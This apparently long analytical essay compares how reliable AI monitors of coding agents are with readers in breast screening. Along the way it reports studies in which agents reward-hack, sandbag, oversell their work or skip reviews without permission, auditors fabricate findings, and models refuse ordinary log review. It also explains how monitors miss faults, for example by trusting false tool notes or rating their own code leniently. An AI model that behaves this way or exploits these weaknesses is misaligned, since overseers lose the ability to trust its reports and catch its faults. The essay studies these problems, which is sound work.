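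Many pathologists objected to the suggestion that a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong, as the trade magazine CLP reported in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*. They had a point, because disagreeing with a panel is not always an error. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that pathology has no perfect standard of accuracy, and that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. Later tests may not show which diagnosis was right either. In all ten of the cases that El Sheikh and colleagues chose, the follow-up procedure found no atypia or cancer and the next mammogram was normal, yet the specialists disagreed about what the first biopsy had shown.

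A monitor's error is hard to define when experts disagree. If experienced engineers are split on whether "clean up my branches" allowed an agent to delete them, a false alarm is only a flag that the majority would not have raised. The monitor's score then depends partly on who supplied the answers. *HistoBreastCAD*, which tests AI models on images of breast tissue, therefore evaluates a model's performance against reference labels separately from its agreement with individual readers. Two human readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.51, while the models agreed with them at only 0.21 to 0.32.

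A team can reduce the problem by having several engineers judge each test case independently, then reporting the monitor's accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases. If the monitor disagrees with a unanimous judgment, it is probably wrong. A flag on a split case may usefully show that the instruction was ambiguous, and the agent could ask the user what they meant. Readers can often tell which cases are difficult. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists matched the reference 82% of the time when they felt no need for a second opinion and 63% when they wanted one.

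### Independence once the truth is known

Two good readers should agree more often than chance, because both respond to real problems. This agreement is compatible with the odds calculation in the previous section, which requires only *conditional independence*, meaning that the readers' errors are unrelated among harmful commands and, separately, among sound ones.

Kappa can't show whether this condition holds. In the worked example, the errors are independent by assumption and both readers are fairly accurate, yet the kappa between them is only 0.02 because nearly all their flags are false alarms, which mostly fall on different commands. A higher kappa could mean that the readers had become better at recognising harm or had begun to raise the same false alarms. To tell which, the team has to compare their verdicts on known harmful commands and, separately, on known sound ones.

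If the errors are not independent, the team has to calculate the engineer's likelihood ratio from the commands that the monitor flagged, because her accuracy on those may differ from her accuracy overall. The monitor in the example flags 95 harmful commands and 1,998 sound ones. The next table shows how changing one of her error rates on those commands affects the probability of harm.

| Engineer's errors on flagged commands | Harm if she agrees with the flag | Harm if she rejects it |
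|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of harmful ones, objects to 5% of sound ones | 43% | 1.0% |
| Misses 20% of harmful ones, objects to 30% of sound ones | 11% | 1.3% |
| Misses 50% of harmful ones, objects to 5% of sound ones | 32% | 2.4% |

The first row repeats the original assumption. In the second, both readers mistake the same harmless commands for harmful ones, perhaps because the commands delete files that only look important. Her agreement with a flag is then much weaker evidence of harm, and the probability of harm is 11% instead of 43%.

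In the last row, the engineer misses half of the harmful commands that the monitor flags, and a flag she rejects has a 2.4% chance of being right. That is above the action threshold of about 2.0% that applies when a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, so her clearance is no longer enough to let the command run. Because the monitor flags 95 of every 100 harmful commands, she can't be catching 80% of harmful commands overall if she misses half of the flagged ones. A team that believed the 80% figure must have measured it on easier cases, such as test commands with obvious faults. The team should measure her accuracy again on flagged commands.

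Shared misses let harmful commands through unflagged. If the engineer's errors were independent of the monitor's, she would catch four of the five harmful commands it misses, and the either-flag rule would catch 99% of harmful commands. If she has the same blind spots and misses all five, the rule catches 95%, the same as the monitor alone. Her reading of unflagged commands then produces only false alarms.

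### Errors that language models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, and there is now good evidence that they share many errors. The usual measure is error correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The error correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.39.

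A formula from survey statistics converts that figure into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

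Some of those errors may be reasonable minority readings, since people also disagreed about many of the items. But Kohli found about the same effective number, 2.0, on a test with fixed answers that asked which of two responses was better. The difficulty of the items that divided people explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

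Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among typical human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

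A team that uses one model to write code and a related model to check it should therefore expect the checker to miss many of the first model's mistakes. It should also be careful about treating agreement among monitors as confirmation, because three monitors that flag the same command may provide little more evidence than one.

### Monitors that trust the author or the tool

A monitor's verdict can also depend on how the team presents the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions under three arrangements. In the first, the model wrote a code change and rated it in the same response. In the second, it rated the change in a later reply. In the third, it rated the same change in a new conversation, where the change was part of the user's message.

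When a model rated its changes in a new conversation, the chance that it rated a working change above a failing one was 0.99. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model gave the rating in a later reply, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response as the change. The models' ratings rose mainly for their failed changes, which a monitor most needs to catch. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

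Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model really was. Khullar and colleagues point out that testing a monitor on code written by people or other models can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be when it checks its own work. Starting a new conversation for each review easily removes this bias, but does not fill any gap in the model's knowledge of the code.

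A monitor can also pick up errors from the tools it consults. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models from four companies pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and others falsely listed an existing check as missing.

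False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. An alarm prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to look. A monitor that clears code because an analyser marked it safe is repeating the analyser's verdict, so the team shouldn't count the two as separate readers. The same concern supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its auto mode monitor.

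Liu and Gao also tried to make the models more sceptical. At first, the instruction that worked best presented the assurances as claims to verify, but it failed when they repeated the test on new code. A separate request to check each note against the code, followed by an audit that showed which notes had failed, worked better and raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

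### Choosing a monitor from another model family

Using a monitor from another company avoids some problems but does little to make errors independent. Such a monitor did not write the code it reviews, and Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when one model rated another's work. But in Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60.

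Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found the same with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the leading models in the study, error correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. These results fit the finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, although neither paper establishes why.

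The errors of leading models correlated much less with those of five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaging only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a weak judge can be independent without being useful. A rough calculation from these figures shows the trade-off between independence and accuracy. Suppose a strong model judges 1,000 pairs of responses and gets 80 wrong, and a second model judges the same pairs. Each pair has only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, one of them is wrong.

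| Second judge | Objects to wrong verdicts (of 80) | Objects to right verdicts (of 920) | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 | 50% |
| 92% accurate, error correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| 66% accurate, error correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 | 13% |

The correlated strong judge catches fewer than half as many errors as an independent one would. The weak judge catches 12 more than the correlated one but raises 272 more false objections. Whether to accept that trade-off depends on how serious a miss would be, as it did for the engineer. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their panels. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models from different companies still did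 better, at 93.3%, despite their shared errors.

A human reader may provide more independence than a second AI system, because people and AI systems can miss different things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which an AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those radiologists missed. The sample is small, and because it contains only disagreements, it can't show how many cancers both would miss. But it suggests that a human reader can catch some errors that a second AI system would miss.

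A team can measure how much a particular monitor adds by mixing its own agent's known failures with sound outputs and counting what each candidate monitor flags. The candidates may rank differently than on a general test, because a monitor that scores slightly lower overall may catch more of this agent's mistakes. The test should present the outputs exactly as the monitor will see them in use, including any notes from other tools. The team should repeat it whenever the agent or the monitor changes.

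## How often AI monitors of other AI are right

Published tests differ widely on how far a monitor can be trusted. In one recent test, a quarter of the monitor's flags were right, while in another, nine out of ten were. Before comparing such figures, a team needs to know what information the monitor was given, who decided the right answers, and how many of the test cases were faulty.

### What goes in and what comes out

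Most monitors of this kind are general-purpose language models with detailed instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built one to find models that cheat on its tests, because it had too many transcripts for people to read. A transcript records a session, including the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran and their results.

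According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the reviewing model receives the transcript and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and ends with a general "other" category. The reviewer also sees the tested model's score and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug. For each kind of cheating it finds, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.

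Three different models review each transcript. In its published results, CAISI counted a case as cheating if the models' average confidence was at least 5. This can give a different result from a majority vote. Scores of 9, 4 and 2 average 5, so the case counts as cheating although only one model reached the cut-off. Scores of 6, 6 and 2 average 4.7, so the case doesn't count although two models reached it. Averaging helps when one model detects something the others missed, but does harm when one model habitually gives high scores.

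### Flags from real coding sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a monitor to search 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. One of the monitor's two rubrics covered overselling, where an agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than it is. The other covered agents that weaken or skip a review of their work without permission.

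The monitor, Claude Opus 5, decided whether the behaviour was present, whether the case was a close call and whether it was severe. While refining the rubrics, Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case against each severe flag and then decide whether to withdraw it. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubrics.

| | SWE-chat sessions flagged | Of which severe | Transluce sessions flagged | Of which severe |
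|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakened or skipped review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The percentages are the shares of all sessions that the monitor flagged, which may differ from the shares in which the agents misbehaved. The researchers spot-checked severe flags and compared the monitor with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand, but nobody established the right answer for every session. If the monitor caught 90% of severe cases and wrongly marked 1% of other sessions as severe, a flag rate of 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of 1.0%, and about half the severe flags would be wrong.

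The sessions from Transluce suggest that the monitor did better than that. It marked no more than about 0.1% of them as severe, so its false positive rate there can't have been much higher than that. If the rate was equally low in SWE-chat, about 95% of the severe flags were right. But the public sessions may have been harder to judge. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules that the agents could break.

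The study's rough base rates for serious misbehaviour in ordinary use are about 2% in the public sessions and 0.1% or less in the others. Most tests of monitors contain a far larger share of faulty cases, which inflates the monitors' measured precision.

### A monitor that flagged most of what it read

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking assistant that had to follow 20 rules. Computer programs could check 16 of them from the record. The other four told the assistant to mention upgrades, suggest a return flight, get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, and keep internal pricing secret. For these, an AI judge read the rule, part of the conversation and the evidence from the assistant's tools, then gave a verdict with a one-sentence reason.

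Two of the researchers independently labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one (a kappa of 0.985). The judge's labels matched theirs on 39.6% of the other 207.

| | People found a violation | People found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge did not flag | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases, while the people found violations in 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations but also flagged 73% of the cases without one, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. A flag raised the probability of a violation from 20% to 24%. If only 2% of cases contained violations, a flag would raise the probability to 2.5%. A pass from the judge was more informative than a flag, since only 4 of the 48 cases it passed contained a violation.

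Both annotators also wrote the paper, so their labels should be treated with some caution. For the rule on confirmation, however, a program separately checked for booking changes made without earlier confirmation, and found none in hundreds of cases that the judge had flagged. The assistant hardly ever changed a booking, so there was seldom anything for the customer to confirm.

Before comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, the researchers ran it repeatedly on 50 conversations. It gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, but that consistency did not make it accurate.

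Training can make over-flagging worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning each investigation looked, or on identifying a planted behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Basing the reward on comparisons between pairs of investigations worked better, but to keep false alarms low, they also had to include models with nothing to find.

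### Cheating or honest failure

An agent that reports a better result than it achieved may have cheated or made a mistake it didn't notice. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can tell the two apart. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence.

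A program replayed every action in a fresh copy of the simulation and checked whether either kind of cheating had occurred, so no person or AI system had to make that judgment. Of the 60 sessions, 14 contained cheating, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two. The monitors received the record of the agent's actions and a list of the changes each action had made.

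| Monitor | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, looking for the two named kinds of cheating | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, looking for anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, looking for anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

For the small Llama model, changing the instructions reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini was better at distinguishing sessions with cheating from those without. Nine of its ten flags were right, but about a quarter of the sessions contained cheating. If only 2% had contained cheating and its error rates were the same, about 37% of its flags would be right.

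Even that figure is very uncertain, because one false alarm among 35 honest failures is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 15%. At a 2% base rate, precision would then be anywhere from 57% down to 8%. A team that would act on a flag at 57% might well ignore one at 8%, so it would need to test many more honest failures before using the results to set policy.

The fixed-rule program did best partly because its rules match the definitions used for the labels. When a team can define a fault that precisely, it should use a program to check for that fault and use the monitor only for faults that no rule describes.

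### Nearly every cheat, and thousands of false alarms

The largest set of checked transcripts in these tests comes from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its MALT collection contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR's staff reviewed 2,690 of them and found behaviour of concern in 1,676, or 62%. METR warns that this is not the rate at which agents normally misbehave, because it searched for bad behaviour and deliberately produced much of it. On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of those without any.

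Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The news site OpenTools, in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, put the reward hacking figure at about 98%.

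Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day and 2% contain reward hacking. A monitor with 98% sensitivity would catch 1,960 of the 2,000 cases, but a 5% false positive rate would add 4,900 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take more than 1,100 hours, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may become less careful. If only 0.1% of transcripts contained reward hacking, the monitor would catch 98 cases and raise 4,995 false alarms. OpenTools reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would fit a base rate of about 3% if its monitor had the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

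| Test | Who or what set the right answer | Faulty cases in the test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, AI judge | Two of the researchers | 20% | 90% | 73% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Kezendirane, Gemini | Replay by a program | 24% | 64% | 2% | 37% | 3% |
| Hall and Thompson, reward hacking | METR's reviewers | 62%, all behaviours | About 98% | 5% | 29% | 2% |
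| Hall and Thompson, sandbagging | METR's reviewers | 62%, all behaviours | About 80% | 5% | 25% | 2% |

A monitor that catches more misbehavior doesn't necessarily produce flags that are much more reliable. At a 2% base rate and a 5% false positive rate, raising sensitivity from 80% to 98% increases precision, the share of flags that are correct, only from 25% to 29%. Keeping sensitivity at 80% and cutting the false positive rate to 1% would increase precision to 62%. METR concludes that monitors are useful when people can review some false alarms, but need significant improvement for settings where very few are acceptable.

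The sensitivity figures may also overstate how much monitors catch in everyday use. METR found its examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so the test omits any cheating that all these methods missed. It produced the sandbagging examples mostly by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then editing mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. METR says these examples are often obvious. It considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

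Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs for Hall and Thompson, who kept their instructions close to METR's original wording, so the models' accuracy could not be measured there. Yet Opus 5 did a similar job for Transluce. A team therefore has to test whether its monitor will review transcripts under the exact instructions the team plans to use, and decide what happens to a transcript when the monitor refuses.

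Hall and Thompson suggest that today's monitors are better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. If a monitor's error rates are known, the true rate can be calculated from the share of transcripts it flags. In the company above, the monitor flags 6.86% of transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate, then dividing by the 98% detection rate minus that 5%, gives the true rate of 2%. But the calculation needs an accurate false positive rate. If the real figure were 4%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of about 3% instead of 2%.

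### Why accuracy depends on the type of fault

A single accuracy figure can leave out large differences between monitors. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models detected cheating in 5,021 responses and agent sessions from six public collections. It kept each collection's labels, which came from people, AI judges or fixed rules, and aimed for similar numbers of cheating and honest examples. At the same cut-off of 50 out of 100, the false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. If 2% of cases involved cheating, no more than 48% of Gemini's flags and 5% of GPT-5 Nano's would be correct, even if both models caught every cheat.

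| Type of cheating | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy | GPT-5 Nano, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code that computes the score | 99.7% | 57.8% |
| Padding an answer to look better | 94.7% | 66.2% |
| Deception | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Passing a check without solving the task | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Interfering with the test environment | 67.4% | 79.1% |

Gemini was almost perfect on one type and wrong about a third of the time on another. GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker monitor overall, did better on interference with the test environment, although that category had at most 43 examples. The four strongest models that completed the whole test caught about 25 to 28 percentage points less of the cheating in the two collections of long sessions where agents used tools than they did elsewhere. Those collections differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the cause, but they most resemble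 the work that companies give to agents.

How often a monitor is right depends partly on whether the fault leaves evidence in what the monitor reads. METR found that seeing an agent's reasoning greatly helped monitors detect sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Reward hacking is usually visible in the agent's code, while sandbagging can look like an ordinary failure. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than active misbehaviour. To establish that an agent never ran a required review, for example, a monitor has to check the whole session. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a monitor reading one transcript at a time misses failures visible only when several are compared.

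A monitor can also have the evidence of a fault and still not flag it. Kezendirane tested a kind of cheating that the instructions didn't name, in which the agent raised its completion rate by adding extra orders to its list and completing them. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it, in 5 sessions and then in 25 new ones, even when told to flag anything that raised the score without real progress. With the full record, the small Llama model flagged all 25 of the new sessions and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. A person who read the models' explanations might therefore have caught the cheating that Gemini didn't flag, but might also have dismissed a correct flag from Llama.

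A team should therefore decide separately how much authority to give each type of flag. The judge that Mishra and colleagues tested shows how much that choice matters.

| Rule | Severity set by the researchers | Share of the judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Mention upgrades | Low | 65% |
| Keep internal pricing secret | High | 18% |
| Suggest a return flight | Low | 12% |
| Get confirmation before changing a booking | Critical | 0% |

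However high the stakes, a flag has to be right some of the time to be worth acting on. The judge's flags on the critical rule, confirmations, were always wrong, so the team should ignore them and use the program, which can check the record for the booking change and the customer's consent. Pricing flags were right 18% of the time, so acting on one makes sense if a leak is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible. Return-flight flags were right 12% of the time, so acting on one makes sense only if a missed suggestion is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe of a minor sales rule.

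A team needs to count right and wrong flags of each type in its own work, and it needs enough cases of each type. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms on 30 fault-free transcripts, its false positive rate could be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 fault-free transcripts with no false alarms. Until the team has enough cases of a rarely seen type of fault, a person should check any flag for it before anything irreversible depends on that flag.

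## Sending disagreements to a third reader in breast screening

Radiologists were checking one another's flags long before AI systems could read mammograms. Screening programmes learn of later diagnoses, so they can count the cancers a panel dismissed as well as the ones it caught. Few software teams know as much about the flags they dismiss. Several European programmes have now used an AI system for one of the readings, and their records show what radiologists do with a flag that no colleague supports.

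### How two radiologists settle a disagreement

In Norway's programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the woman gets a normal result. If either gives a 2 or higher, they discuss the images and decide whether to call her back. When they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist. Some British centres send only disagreements to arbitration, while others also send cases that both readers flagged.

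Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women who attended the Norwegian programme between 2006 and 2017. The counts in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Called back | Cancers found | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 | 1.9% |
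| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 10,970 (77%) | 2,327 | 16% |

For 23% of the cancers that screening found, one of the two radiologists had passed the woman, which is the main argument for a second read. Experts then discuss the flagged women, so that fewer come in for tests they don't need. They dismissed about 30,000 of the 50,000 flagged women, nearly all of whom were healthy. But 117 of the dismissed women were diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening, and the next screening found cancer in another 277. In total, 1.3% of the dismissed women were diagnosed within about two years, more than twice the rate of about 0.5% among women whom both radiologists had passed.

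### What changes when one reader is an AI system

An earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots for radiologists to check. In a British study from 2005, it put an average of 1.59 false marks on each woman's mammograms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.12 for a newer system from Google. That rate is low enough for a programme to treat the system as a reader with its own vote.

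An AI reader disagrees with a radiologist more often than a second radiologist would, even if it flags no more women. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used the records of 122,969 Norwegian screenings to estimate what would happen if an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists. The researchers set the AI to flag 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist. Two radiologists had sent 8.8% of examinations to discussion, whereas a radiologist and the AI would have sent 10.4%. If each reader flags 5.8%, these figures imply that two radiologists both flag about 2.8% of examinations, but a radiologist and the AI both flag only about 1.2%.

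Less overlap makes the pair more likely to catch each other's misses, but it also leaves the panel with more flags that only one reader supports. The panel has less information when that reader is an AI system. British arbitrators normally see each human reader's written comments and the area they marked on a diagram. Google's system draws boxes around suspicious areas without giving a score or a reason. It also doesn't use a woman's earlier mammograms, which arbitrators often have.

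### How a Swedish panel treated each reader's flags

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD shows how much the source of a flag can matter. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues counted the results for every combination of readers.

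| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Called back | Cancers found | Cancers per call-back | Cancers per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28% |

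The panel called back women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. Among the women it called back, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, against 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist. These rates cover only the women the panel chose to call back, so they don't show that the AI's flags were six times as good or that the panel was wrong to distrust them.

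But a stricter panel raises the yield among call-backs whatever the quality of the flags. Suppose a panel receives 1,000 flags, 10 of them on women with cancer, and ranks them by how suspicious the images look. If it calls back the top 140 and finds 8 cancers, the yield is about 6%. If it calls back only the top 45 from the same flags and finds 6 cancers, the yield rises to about 13%, but the panel misses two more cancers.

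*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* gives a real example of this effect. An AI system scored abnormalities for which radiologists had already called women back. Dropping those with the lowest scores would have raised the yield from 12.8% to 16.5% but lowered the share of cancers caught from 96.7% to 91.1%.

Multiplying the share of women called back by the yield gives the number of cancers found per flag, which removes most of the distortion. The result is about 1.0% for the AI alone (4.6% × 22%) and about 0.5% for one radiologist alone (14.2% × 3.4%). So a lone flag from the AI led to a cancer being found about twice as often as one from a radiologist, not six times as often. The comparison rests on only 28 cancers, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 about one time in eleven. But the panel sent home 95% of the women whom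 only the AI had flagged, so it had less opportunity to find cancers among them.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers suspected radiologists of relying less on the AI than on a colleague, but also acknowledged that the AI may have flagged signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. Cancers that later appeared among the women the panel sent home would help to distinguish between these explanations and show whether the panel was too strict. If these cancers were more common among women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a radiologist, the panel was applying a higher threshold to the AI.

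The other rows show the value of a reader who makes different mistakes. When one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, a flag from the second radiologist raised the share of cases in which cancer was found from 0.5% to 1.4%, while a flag from the AI raised it to 9.7%. When both radiologists had flagged the case, a flag from the AI raised the share from 1.4% to 28%, again about a 20-fold increase. The panel's decisions can't explain why cancer was found so much more often with the AI's support. The panel only found cancers in women it called back, but it called back more women when two radiologists agreed than when one radiologist and the AI did.

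The absence of an AI flag was therefore informative too. The panel called back 623 women whom the AI had cleared and found 18 cancers, or one for every 35 women. Not calling them back would have spared the other 605 women extra tests but missed all 18 cancers, at least until they were found some other way. That trade-off is probably a bad one in cancer screening, but it could be reasonable in software, where a false alarm might waste half an hour and a missed fault not much more.

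### What arbitration protects and what it loses

The ScreenTrustCAD figures don't show what happened to the women the panel did not recall, but Warren and colleagues could count the later cancers in their own study. Using the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, they compared the decisions of the original two readers with a version in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two radiologists and specialist radiographers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases by their centre's usual rules. Their decisions did not affect the women, who had received their results years earlier.

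The analysis covers 45,602 women and excludes cases the AI could not read, such as those of women with breast implants. It counts a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. That includes 352 cancers found at the original screening, 136 diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), and 235 found at the next screening three years later. In the table, a case counts as flagged before arbitration if either reader flagged it.

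| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Caught, of cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Caught, of interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Caught, of cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitration protects healthy women from the readers' false alarms. With the AI as second reader, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 women a needless call-back. The final results were about as good as those of two human readers, and the first round of reading needed only one person. That could be enough for a programme whose only aim is to save radiologists' time.

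Before arbitration, the AI and a human reader had together flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that the original screening missed, while the two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21. Arbitration cut the AI pair's lead from 73 cancers to 10, which would be disappointing for a programme that wants to find cancers earlier.

Altogether, the arbitrators in the AI arm decided not to call back 117 women with cancer and about 3,900 without, or roughly 33 women without cancer for each woman with it. If finding a cancer at that stage is worth more than 33 needless call-backs, the arbitrators were too strict on average. They could have called back only some of these women, but to catch more of the cancers they needed to pick them out from thousands of similar cases, and the follow-up tests might not have found the cancer in every woman they called back.

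### The 93 cancers that the AI flagged and the arbitrators dismissed

The AI had flagged 93 of those 117 women. Thirteen of the 93 had cancers that the original screening found, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the 3,124 AI flags they saw on women without cancer. So 3.9% of the women whose AI flags the arbitrators dismissed had cancer (93 of 2,400), about six times the rate among women whom neither reader had flagged.

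That figure makes the AI look better than it was, because the AI sometimes flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place. Experts could locate the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and they compared its position with the AI's marks.

| Where the AI put its marks | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
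| Only in the wrong place | 36 |

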